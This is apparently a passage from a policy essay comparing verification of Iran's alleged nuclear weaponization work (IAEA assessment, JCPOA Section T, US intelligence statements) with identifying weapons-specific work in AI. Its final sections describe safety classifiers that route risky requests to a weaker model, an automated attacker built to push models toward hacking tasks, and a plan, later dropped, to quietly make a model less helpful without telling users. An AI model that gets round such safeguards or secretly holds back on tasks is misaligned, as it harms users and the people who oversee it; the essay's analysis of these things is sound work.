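The Board's 35 members adopted the IAEA resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015) by consensus on 15 December. They "noted" the Final Assessment, and also noted that the two sides had carried out the Road-map on schedule and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". They did not endorse the assessment or say that Iran had answered the agency's questions.

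The Board also agreed to end 12 resolutions on Iran, passed between 2003 and 2012, once the agency had verified Iran's first steps under the nuclear deal. A new agenda item on the deal would then replace the old one. It would remain for ten years or until the agency reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, whichever came first.

Samore had wanted the Board to state that new information could reopen the investigation. The resolution does not say this, but it asks the director general to report at any time if he has reasonable grounds for concern, and it leaves intact the agency's right to verify that Iran meets its safeguards obligations. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, and Ensher insisted that closing the item would not prevent new inquiries. Ensher specifically mentioned inquiries into new concerns about weaponization, according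 to USIP.

### Iran's written rejection

Iran sent the agency its own assessment on 7 January 2016, and the agency circulated it as INFCIRC/893. In the French version, the IAEA's *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016), Iran categorically rejected claims that it had ever had an organization or a coordinated effort for weapons work. It again called the "alleged studies" documentation a forgery.

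Iran also listed 11 findings that it said supported its position, but it chose them selectively. For example, it quoted the agency's remark that some explosive modeling has conventional military uses, but left out the finding in the same paragraph that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device. Iran accepted the finding that there were no credible indications of weapons work after 2009, and objected only that the agency should have reached the same conclusion about every year.

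As a fallback, Iran wrote in the same reply that if the agency meant scientific research on dual-use technologies, that research had always had civilian or conventional military purposes, and the Nonproliferation Treaty had never prohibited it. This is a respectable legal argument about detonators, but it doesn't help with a model of a nuclear explosive, which is not a dual-use technology in any ordinary sense.

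Not all Iranian politicians kept to the official line. President Rouhani falsely said that the IAEA and its Board had admitted that Iran never strayed from its peaceful path. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, said that the agency had found "some research" and that all its members had a right to such studies, according to USIP.

Iran explained that the negotiators had expected disagreement, so they had included a paragraph in the Road-map under which Iran would present its own written assessment of the agency's report. Both sides had therefore arranged in July to finish the process without agreeing on the facts.

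### Whether the Board should have closed the file

Critics complained that the Board had closed the file to save the nuclear deal, and they were largely right about the motive. According to Davenport, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in October that Iran would not complete some of its obligations until the Board ended the investigation. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* records that the secretary of Iran's national security council repeated the condition in November. The six powers that had negotiated the deal then wrote the resolution. The Jordan Times' *UN watchdog decides to close nuclear weapons probe of Iran* reported that the Board had chosen to support the deal instead of dwelling on Iran's past.

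The deal also gave Iran little reason to be candid. Landau and Asculai (2015), in *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past*, pointed out that sanctions relief required only that the agency submit a report, not that it be satisfied with Iran's answers. They thought Iran had been "let off the hook". FDD (2015) argued that without Iran's cooperation the file "simply cannot be closed". Albright and his colleagues compared Iran to a defendant whose denials nobody would count as cooperation.

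The practical objection was that inspectors needed to understand the old program to recognize a new one. Heinonen called that understanding a baseline and noted that Iran had not let the agency interview key people. William Tobey, another Belfer Center specialist, asked where the explosives chamber from Parchin had gone, what Iran was using it for, and whether there were others.

In defense of the decision, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* argued that Iran was not going to admit to a weapons program after denying it for decades. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation added that the deal's monitoring was designed on the assumption that Iran was already close to being able to build a weapon, and was meant to work whether or not Iran admitted anything. Persbo thought even the missing chamber would stop mattering if the agency could eventually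 account for all of Iran's nuclear material.

This reply is convincing about uranium, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure their output without knowing what a committee decided in 2003. It is less convincing about weaponization, which may involve no uranium. To find that work, investigators need to know which people, workshops and equipment to watch, and Iran had been least helpful on these subjects. Graham Allison of the Belfer Center noted that American and Israeli intelligence agencies claimed to know enough from their own sources. Tobey answered that intelligence had failed badly in Iraq, partly because inspectors had left in 1998.

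The critics were probably right about what the agency lost, but they had no convincing plan for getting it. Years of sanctions had not produced a confession. If the Board had kept the file open and Iran had carried out its threat, the same questions would probably have remained unanswered, without the deal's limits on enrichment.

The six powers could have made more of the later sanctions relief depend on the broader conclusion, which would require the agency to examine Iran's nuclear history in detail. According to Persbo, some officials opposed this because they thought Iran might never be able to explain its past well enough. Under the final terms, the next stage of relief would come when the agency reached that conclusion or in October 2023, whichever was earlier, so Iran could get the relief by waiting.

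Kerry had promised that closing the file would not stop the agency from investigating further, and in 2019 it opened an inquiry into undeclared sites. But that inquiry concerned uranium, which Iran's safeguards agreement plainly covered. To investigate weapons work that involved no nuclear material, the agency would have to rely largely on the 2015 deal's list of prohibited activities.

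## A written list of banned activities: the 2015 nuclear deal and what followed

The JCPOA's list of prohibited weapons work is a single paragraph, Section T, in a long technical annex. In it, Iran promised not to engage in four kinds of activity "which could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device". Section T named particular weapons-specific activities and banned them whether or not they involved uranium, whereas the Nonproliferation Treaty doesn't define "manufacture" and safeguards agreements apply to nuclear material.

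### The four categories

The deal's text, as the UN Security Council (2016) published it, rules out work on:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;

- multipoint explosive detonation systems suitable for a nuclear explosive device;

- instruments for recording explosions, such as very fast cameras, if they are suitable for developing such a device;

- neutron sources driven by explosives, and specialized materials for them.

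In every category, the ban covers acquiring and using as well as designing and developing. Iran could have broken its promise just by obtaining a finished computer model from abroad.

The Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union, could make exceptions for two of the categories, approving multipoint systems and recording instruments for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. It had no power to approve bomb models or explosively driven neutron sources. This roughly matches the difference between work with few uses besides nuclear weapons and work with none.

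Writing the list this way avoided the hardest part of Foster's purpose test, because an inspector who found a computer model of a bomb would not have to establish why someone had made it. But the word "suitable" brings back some of the dispute over purpose. In 2015 Iran showed the IAEA conventional munitions that used multipoint initiation, and the agency judged that the technology had features relevant to a nuclear weapon. If that made it "suitable", Iran needed the commission's approval to continue, and would have had to describe its munitions to a body that included the United States. A government whose munitions program was entirely conventional might well have preferred not to do that.

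The list is also short. Of the 12 areas in the 2011 Annex, it directly covers computer modeling, multipoint initiation and neutron initiators, and it indirectly covers hydrodynamic experiments by including the instruments that record them. It does not mention EBW detonators on their own, engineering drawings of a warhead, firing systems, or fitting a payload to a missile. Leaving out the detonators was sensible, since they were becoming ordinary industrial goods. Leaving out the missile work was stranger, because Project 111 had been among the best-documented parts of the case against Iran. The negotiators may have thought that too much of it looked like normal missile engineering.

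Section T has no end date, although the sections around it do. The limits on other methods of separating isotopes last 10 years, the cap on enriched uranium 15, monitoring of certain centrifuge parts 20, and monitoring of uranium ore 25. The difference makes sense because a growing civilian program might need more centrifuges but will never need a model of a bomb. Still, Section T lasts only as long as the agreement itself.

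### Who could check it

Section T does not say who should verify Iran's compliance. It mentions monitoring only as a condition for approved uses, without naming a monitor. The section immediately before it requires Iran to let the IAEA in to check its isotope separation work.

This gap became a public dispute in September 2017. Asked whether his agency could verify the section, Amano answered, "Our tools are limited", in an interview that Reuters conducted and that appeared in VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). Elsewhere in the deal, he said, Iran had committed itself to submit declarations, accept safeguards or ensure access. He could see no such commitment in Section T. The main parties took different positions:

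- Russia held that the agency had no authority over Section T, because the text does not mention the agency.

- The United States held that inspectors had to be able to check it. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, said that for the deal to mean anything the parties needed "a common understanding of its terms", according to Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017). She accused Russia of trying to shield Iran, as Reuters' *US envoy slams Russia for bid to shield Iran from IAEA inspections* (2017) reported.

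- The IAEA held that it had the authority and was using it, but wanted the parties to clarify what they expected. Amano said that even a better definition of the technology would help.

The Trump administration was then deciding whether to certify the deal to Congress, so it had a reason to make the gap look large. Blanc (2017), who wrote *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, had worked on carrying out the deal as an Obama administration official, so he had a reason to make it look small. But his legal argument is the stronger one. The deal tasked the IAEA with monitoring all of Iran's nuclear-related commitments, and the Security Council and the agency's Board both confirmed this. In August 2017, the agency reported that it was still verifying several sections, including Section T.

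#### Twenty-four days

Russia's reading is also hard to reconcile with Section Q, which sets out how the agency could gain access to locations Iran had not declared. Section Q applies to undeclared nuclear material and to "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", which plainly include anything on the Section T list.

Under the procedure, the agency would first tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation. If the agency was not satisfied, it could request access in writing, giving its reasons. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concerns. If the two sides had not agreed within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise on what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to do it, which meant the process could take up to 24 days from the request.

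The commission had eight members, and five votes were enough to decide. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had only four votes.

A 24-day delay matters much more for most of the activities in Section T than for uranium, which leaves lasting traces. The agency also needed a specific concern about a specific place before the procedure could start. For work without nuclear material, that concern would usually have come from another government's intelligence.

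Blanc reported that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 percent of its Section T work under the Additional Protocol alone. This is an estimate of the share of situations the agency had the legal power to deal with. The share of forbidden work that inspectors would detect could be lower, because an inspector with the right to enter a university office still needs a reason to choose that office.

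#### What the agency wanted added

According to Blanc, the agency's technical managers wanted to add a baseline declaration, in which Iran would list past work and existing equipment that Section T now covered, and an agreed set of technical specifications for suspicious equipment. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017) reported that Amano mentioned the baseline declaration again that November.

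Even a misleading declaration would have given inspectors something to test later discoveries against, which is the baseline Heinonen had wanted in 2015. Blanc thought a declaration would be of little use because Iran would almost certainly make it incomplete and misleading, but a false statement can help inspectors if they can check it. Iran's first list of detonator accidents in 2014 was useful to the IAEA because the agency could check it and show that it did not fit.

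His objection to specifications is better. If the parties fixed a threshold for a particular instrument, Iran could buy one just below it and claim compliance. He preferred to let the agency judge each case in context. A vague standard, however, gives the inspected state more room to argue, and Iran had used such room before.

None of this showed that Iran was breaking its promise. Blanc pointed out that the deal's opponents in Washington would have publicized any violation that intelligence agencies had found. The IAEA said it had been able to visit every location it needed to. That is only partly reassuring, because the statement does not cover places the agency had no reason to suspect.

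#### How the promise lapsed

Section T was verifiable for only a short time. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, on which the agency had relied for nearly all of its work verifying the section. By then, according to American intelligence, Iran had repeatedly said that none of the deal's limits bound it. In October 2025 Iran declared the whole deal over. The Security Council's older resolutions had already come back into force, but they don't contain a list like Section T's.

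### How American intelligence described the line

Because inspectors had limited means of finding weapons work, the public came to depend on short statements by American intelligence agencies. By Blanc's account, the agencies regularly reaffirmed their 2007 finding that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. From 2019, according to FDD (2024), they wrote every year that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable nuclear device, but they later began to change that wording.

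| Date | Statement on weapons work | Work that would not contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Iran is not undertaking "key nuclear weapons-development activities" | Enrichment, and research too minor or too general to count as "key" |
| July 2024 | None | Any |
| November 2024 | Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" | Bomb models, design studies and perhaps trial components |
| March 2025 | Iran is not building a weapon, and its leader has not authorized a program | The same, without the leader's authorization |

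The March 2024 sentence comes from the annual threat assessment, which covers threats worldwide and is excerpted in The Iran Primer's *2024 U.S. Intelligence Report on Iran* (2024). The omission came in a separate series of reports on Iran, which a 2022 law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to send to Congress. The 2023 report in that series included the sentence, as The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Program* shows, but the July 2024 report, which The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* (2024) prints in full, did not.

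#### What the omission meant

FDD took the change to mean that the agencies no longer believed Iran had paused its work on nuclear weapons, but the report does not say that. An agency may drop a sentence because it now thinks the sentence is false, is no longer sure of it, or has decided that it measures the wrong thing. An American official told the *Wall Street Journal* at the time that the agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon.

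Commentators also paid much attention to the July report's statement that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device". The same words had already appeared in the March assessment, alongside the sentence that later disappeared. They are also broad enough to cover installing advanced centrifuges, which puts a country in a better position to produce a device even if no one is doing weapons research.

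Some evidence suggests that the agencies had weapons research in mind. VOA (2024) noted that American and Israeli officials had told reporters that summer about Iranian computer modeling and metallurgical research useful for nuclear weapons. The reports did not describe the research or explain why Iran was doing it. According to FDD, the *Wall Street Journal* also wrote that the agencies were re-examining their criteria for judging Iran's activities. Most likely, they had learned of work they could not confidently classify, and so stopped asserting that none of Iran's work was "key".

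Section T banned outright any modeling that simulated a nuclear explosive. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, argues that Iran probably broke this ban after 2016, though it acknowledges that cover stories for such modeling are often hard to assess.

#### From activities to a decision

The next report, ODNI's *Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring Act of 2022* (2024), came out that November and was somewhat more reassuring. It stated that as of 26 September Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. This is a weaker statement than the old sentence, though readers could easily think they mean the same thing. A country can spend years on models, initiators and trial components before it builds a weapon. The report also stated that Iran's uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for more than a dozen weapons.

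In March 2025, the director of national intelligence repeated that Iran was not building a weapon (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She added that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. According to Iran Times, the written assessment added that pressure on him to do so had probably built up. Gabbard also said that a long-standing Iranian taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public had eroded.

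This shifted attention from the work in Iranian laboratories to one man's decision. In a foreword to the study by Levite and Dalton, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes that intelligence on a country near the threshold must establish both the status of each piece of a weapon and the intentions behind the effort. The 2024 sentence about key activities addressed the pieces, while the 2025 sentence about authorization addressed intentions and left open how much preparatory work Iranian scientists might do while waiting for an order.

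### Israel's claims of June 2025

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. The Israeli military said its intelligence showed concrete progress on bomb components, and that Iranian scientists had been working on them in secret.

This was a claim about weaponization, and it seemed to contradict what Gabbard had told the Senate 11 weeks earlier. It also went further than the IAEA would, since Grossi had no information pointing to a structured program. President Trump sided with Israel. Asked about Gabbard's assessment, he said, "She's wrong", according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026). Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish assembling one.

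These statements could all be true, because a handful of scientists testing components would not amount to a structured program, and the American wording did not rule out such tests. The governments may have disagreed less about what Iranians were doing than about how much of it should count. Israel considered experiments with components already too much, while the American agencies were waiting for a decision to build.

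However, Israel did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how far the work had gone. Its claim that the steps were unprecedented is also hard to reconcile with its own archive and with the IAEA's account of full-scale implosion tests in 2003. Designing and testing components in 2025 would therefore have been a return to old work. Iran lacked the uranium for a weapon in 2003, so the claim makes more sense if Israel meant that Iran was for the first time preparing a weapon for material it possessed. But then the main new element would be the stockpile, which was already public knowledge.

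Israel also needed to justify an attack it had long planned, so it had a motive to present ambiguous research as a rush to build a bomb. That motive is a reason to want more evidence, but it isn't enough to assume that Israel invented the claim.

### Scientists and SPND as targets

In 2025 Israel also attacked the people and offices it associated with weaponization, though the bombing of enrichment plants got most of the attention. Israeli officials said they had killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. One was Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who, according to the archive's minutes, attended the 2003 meetings on dividing the work into "overt" and "covert" parts. Israel also bombed the headquarters of SPND in Tehran. It had already struck Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin complex, in October 2024. Scientists and sites linked to SPND came under attack again during the war that began in February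 2026.

In March 2019 the United States sanctioned 31 people and organizations connected with SPND. SPND was an obvious target because, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, it had inherited the covert work that continued after the AMAD Plan. According to FDD, American agencies also began writing annually in 2019 that Iran was not undertaking the key weapons activities. Washington evidently believed that Iran was using SPND to keep its weapons specialists together, but had not concluded that they were making a weapon. SPND continued to operate after Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November 2020.

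A target list is evidence of what the attacker believes, but it can't establish what a dead physicist was working on. Abbasi-Davani, for example, had also run the civilian nuclear authority, so an investigator could have classified him as a civilian or a weapons scientist. Israel could treat a man's knowledge as sufficient grounds for an attack, whereas an inspector would have had to show what he was doing with it.

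The strikes also made the historical questions harder to answer. Some of the people the IAEA never managed to interview are now dead. If SPND's offices held computers with bomb models, or workshops held parts, the bombing may have destroyed the best evidence for Israel's claim. It is also uncertain how much the deaths delayed Iran, since the old program kept careful records.

### The American view in 2026

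In March 2026, during the second war, Gabbard submitted a written statement to the Senate saying that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its enrichment capability. She left this out when she spoke. According to the transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said instead that before the new war Iran had been trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. The annual assessment was more tentative and described Iran as intending to try to recover.

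These versions differ on whether Iran was rebuilding a general capability, and both contain very little about weaponization. The written statement mentions only that the agencies were watching for early signs of what Iran's leaders would decide about a weapons program, which implies that the agencies had not yet seen a decision. Neither version includes the previous year's sentence that Iran was not building a weapon, or any statement that it was.

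President Trump was far more definite, telling members of Congress on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked. A day earlier, Grossi had said that the IAEA had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb", according to Time (2026). American intelligence did not support the two-week figure either. The estimate in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* is many times longer, and such estimates cover only how long a project would take, not whether anyone has begun it.

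#### The new supreme leader

Ali Khamenei died in the opening strikes of the war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. In July the *New York Times* reported that American agencies considered Mojtaba more interested in getting a nuclear weapon than his father had been. Officials also believed that the killing had strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which relayed the report.

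Late in the Biden administration, American officials thought Iran, under its previous leader, was looking into a crude weapon. The new leader reportedly favored a thermonuclear warhead, a much more powerful type, for a long-range missile. Building one would require far more weapons-specific work than a crude device, which would take longer and give outsiders more to notice.

But the officials were describing the son's views from old information, much of it public statements and intercepted conversations from before the war. Since then he had been in hidding, with limited contact even with his own officials. He may have wanted a bomb when his father was responsible for the decision, but he might judge the risks differently once he had to make it himself. He might equally have become more determined after the strike that killed his father and injured him.

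The same agencies had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons development, though they had seen Iran preserving what was left, including by moving centrifuges to a fortified underground site known as Pickaxe Mountain. Hiding centrifuges protects a general capability that would be useful for a weapon, but a government that wanted only to enrich again, or to have something to bargain with, would also want them out of reach of bombs.

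### What nobody could verify in late 2026

In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, a step it had avoided in June 2025. Neither the referral nor the 2025 noncompliance finding was a finding that Iran was making a weapon.

Two months later the agency reported that it could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the facilities bombed in 2025. The agency was particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was, what condition it was in for safeguards purposes or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed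 it was in a tunnel network that had been among the targets.

None of this is evidence of weapons work. The agency reported that it could not see the uranium. Someone could be making a bomb with it, it could be under rubble, or Iran, having been bombed twice, could be keeping its location secret for fear that telling inspectors would help an enemy destroy it. Refusing access still breaks Iran's obligations, but it does little to show whether Iran has a weapons project.

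The loss of access also makes the absence of evidence of weapons work less reassuring, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Iran has a secret weapons project. If inspectors and intelligence agencies together would detect such a project 80 percent of the time, finding no evidence should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. If they would detect it 20 percent of the time, finding no evidence should lower the estimate only to about 17 percent.

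The chance of detection probably fell less for weaponization than for uranium, because most evidence of weapons work had always come from intelligence, which continued after the inspectors left. But a team that wants a usable weapon must eventually take enriched uranium out of storage and turn it into metal. While inspectors were measuring Iran's stockpile, they had a good chance of noticing that step, even if they had missed earlier weapons work. By November 2026 they could no longer count on noticing it, because Iran's 60 percent uranium had not been measured since the first war.

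## Candidates for weapons-specific work in AI development

In Iran's case, the weapon was one identifiable product, a nuclear warhead, and the dispute was over whether anyone was working on it. AI has no single equivalent. A model might help an army choose targets, help someone make a biological weapon, or help a hacker break into a power company, and work that matters for one of these may be irrelevant to the others.

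The law is also different. Iran had promised never to make nuclear weapons, so weapons-specific work was evidence of a broken promise. No comparable treaty stops a government from putting an AI model into a targeting system. The four-class scale still works for AI if "no other use" means no credible purpose except an attack. But a high grade then shows only what the work is for, not that anyone has broken a rule.

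### What plays the part of enrichment

General training is the nearest thing in AI development to uranium enrichment. Companies train a frontier model by running thousands of specialized chips in a data center to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares nuclear inspection with possible checks on this training. Inspectors in both fields would have to track dual-use equipment across a whole country without exposing its owners' secrets.

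Training and enrichment have similar results on the four tests. Training fails on exclusivity because nearly all of its uses are legitimate. It is necessary in that anyone who wants a highly capable model has to train one or obtain someone else's. Outsiders can observe it fairly well because large data centers are hard to hide. It is not organizationally separate, because a company trains the same model for all its customers.

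Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it is enriched enough for reactor fuel. General training of AI models has a similar effect. A company that teaches a model to find and repair software faults also teaches it much of what an attacker needs.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. The amount of computing used in a training run roughly indicates how capable the model may be, but more computing improves the model at almost everything, so no amount is suspicious in the way that Iran's enrichment to 60 percent was.

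Models are also much easier to copy than uranium. A model's weights are a file, and a rival may not even need that file to copy the model. The American company Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to "distill" its Claude models, which means collecting their answers to train a competing model. So an inspector who had counted every chip in a rival's country could still underestimate what the rival could build.

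### Fitting models into weapons, targeting and command systems

Project 111 studied how to fit a new payload into an existing missile. The closest equivalent in AI is fitting an existing model into a military system, and the United States has done this on a large scale.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", automated decision-making, intelligence and logistics. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements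 with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the military has already used commercial models to analyze targets in Iran.

Military use of AI may be innocent, because armies do a lot of administrative work. More than 1.3 million Defense Department staff have used the Pentagon's main AI platform, presumably most of them for tasks other than choosing targets. The IAEA could learn something from a defence research centre's hiring of a diamond expert, but military involvement is less informative in AI, because the military is openly the customer and the same contract covers supply planning and combat. The timing of a feature's release could help only if the company had claimed a particular purpose for it. If the company said it had built the feature for logistics, investigators could check whether logistics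 units received it first.

Specification is the best of the three tests. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and after the talks broke down it designated the company a supply chain risk. Outsiders can check what the military later does against a contract that rules out a use, but there is almost nothing to check against "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon's position doesn't prove that it wanted autonomous weapons, because a buyer may object to any supplier having a veto.

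The dispute also showed that the weapons-specific work lies in the software around the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Everything on Maven, the system built by the software company Palantir that the military uses to combine intelligence and identify targets, had moved months earlier. If the military can replace the model so quickly, the model is interchangeable. Maven is a targeting system because of the surrounding software, which connects to sensors, maps and commanders.

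An investigator would therefore learn more about weapons work from Palantir than from a company that trains models. But the two kinds of work are not fully separate. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, read the contracts as evidence that the AI companies' engineers work "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

### Training on classified or weapons-relevant data

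Until recently, commercial language models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to have companies train military versions of their models on classified material, The Decoder reported, citing MIT Technology Review. This material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes these as separate versions for military use.

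This candidate does unusually well on organizational separateness. The training would take place in accredited data centers on a copy of the model, the Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would rarely see the data and would need a security clearance to do so. An investigator would know which facilities to ask about but would have difficulty observing the work, because the same arrangements would keep nearly everyone out.

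The customer and the place show that the training is military, but not that it is for weapons. An analyst summarizing surveillance reports could use the same version of the model as an officer choosing what to bomb. To determine the purpose of the training, an investigator would need the specification, especially the tasks the Pentagon used to measure success. The model is probably for targeting if it was graded on picking out launchers, and probably for summarizing reports if it was graded on summaries.

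The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, which farmers and insurers also use. To an observer, the first stage of such a military project would look like an ordinary commercial one, much as the early stages of enrichment do.

It is also uncertain whether such training is necessary. The military was already using models that had never been trained on its classified data, and it planned to use the unclassified trial to see how well models performed before moving to classified material.

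### Specialized biological design tools

Researchers use specialized AI tools to predict how proteins behave and to propose new ones. These tools have a large civilian market in medicine, and a drug company would be expected to use them. That makes them a weak candidate for weapons-specific equipment, even though they do only one kind of work and a general model does many.

Two results that Anthropic published in June 2026 bear on whether anyone needs such tools. In one, a general model called Claude Mythos 5 ran protein design software without human help. It chose where a new molecule should attach, picked the tools and recovered from its mistakes, and it matched or beat skilled human operators. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins it worked on. The model did the work of the specialist who usually runs these tools, but it still depended on the tools.

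In the other test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes to a harmless virus, of a kind used to deliver gene therapies, would affect the assembly of its shell. The models outperformed dedicated protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task, and Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. An inspector who watched only specialized tools would therefore already miss some relevant capability. But Anthropic called shell assembly the simplest property of the virus to predict, so the result doesn't show that general models have made specialized ones unnecessary.

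The customer's identity is the most useful check for telling civilian work from weapons work. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the unpublished data for the virus test, develops gene therapies and so has an obvious reason to want the result. A buyer with no laboratory, patients or publications would need a better explanation for its interest. The specification could help if a user asks a tool to improve a property that a medicine doesn't need. Timing is weak evidence because drug research takes years, so almost any date would be consistent with it.

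### Tooling for offensive cyber operations

A model that can only answer questions is of limited use to a hacker. Developers build software around models, often called scaffolding or a harness, that lets a model run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. Scaffolding designed to carry out a cyberattack is a good candidate for weapons-specific work because someone has to build it on purpose.

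The main legitimate customers for hacking tools are companies that hire people to attack their own systems. Tools that find weaknesses can also be entirely defensive. Anthropic sells businesses a product called Claude Security, which uses its most capable model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. A person then reviews the suggestions. In a 2026 test of its own safeguards, Anthropic also built an automated attacker. The program repeatedly tried to get Anthropic's models to complete simple hacking tasks, and someone who found it on a criminal's computer would reasonably take it for a weapon.

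Permission is a test that the IAEA didn't have. A legitimate security tester has the target owner's agreement, which should predate the attack. This combines the customer and timing tests, and it is hard to fake afterwards. A tool's specification also helps, because a tool meant for fixing flaws has to report them to the owner, while an attacker's tool has to avoid notice. Some security testers do simulate stealthy attackers, so stealth alone wouldn't show that a tool was built for a real attack.

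Tooling is hard to observe because a few people can write it on ordinary computers. It may also be getting less necessary. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with a harness that gave them extra help, while Claude Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. Playing a children's game is very different from attacking a power grid, but if models need less help in general, hackers will probably have less tooling to build.

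### Offering a version with fewer safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and, in collaboration with the US government, released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure.

The two products differ in their safeguards. With Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow" (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*).

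The difference is large for a hacker, if the safeguards hold. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. The difference is small for most other users. TechSpot reports that in Anthropic's own tests of command-line coding, the September successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and 60.9 percent. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

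#### How quickly the difference can change

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by changing which classifiers are running. Iran, by contrast, needed time to enrich uranium further, and inspectors could measure the result.

Anthropic changed the safeguards repeatedly in the model's first months. It had planned to make Fable less helpful with developing frontier models without telling the user. After a hostile reaction, it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, according to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It trained another classifier within about two weeks in June. Fable's safeguards that month also blocked requests to look for vulnerabilities in software, which was left to the restricted product, but by September the general product, Fable 5.1, let every user look for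 them in source code.

Outsiders can easily misread such changes. When Fable 5 came back on sale in July after a suspension, many users thought Anthropic had made the model worse. paddo writes that an outside testing company took a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever this happened, so these users had either missed the notices or not understood them. The testers could check this only because anyone could buy access to Fable, and nobody outside the approved group can check the restricted version in the same way.

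#### Safeguards come last

In the Iranian case, turning a general capability into a weapon took extra work, which investigators could hope to find. With an AI model, the extra work goes into adding safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that a "helpful-only" version of the model exists during training, before the company adds any. An inspector who found a copy without safeguards would have found a normal product of development, and would still have to establish who had used it and for what.

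Even the developer's description of its restricted product can be unclear. One passage of the system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, while another describes it as having no safeguards. The second description may be loosely worded, but an inspector would need to know which was right.

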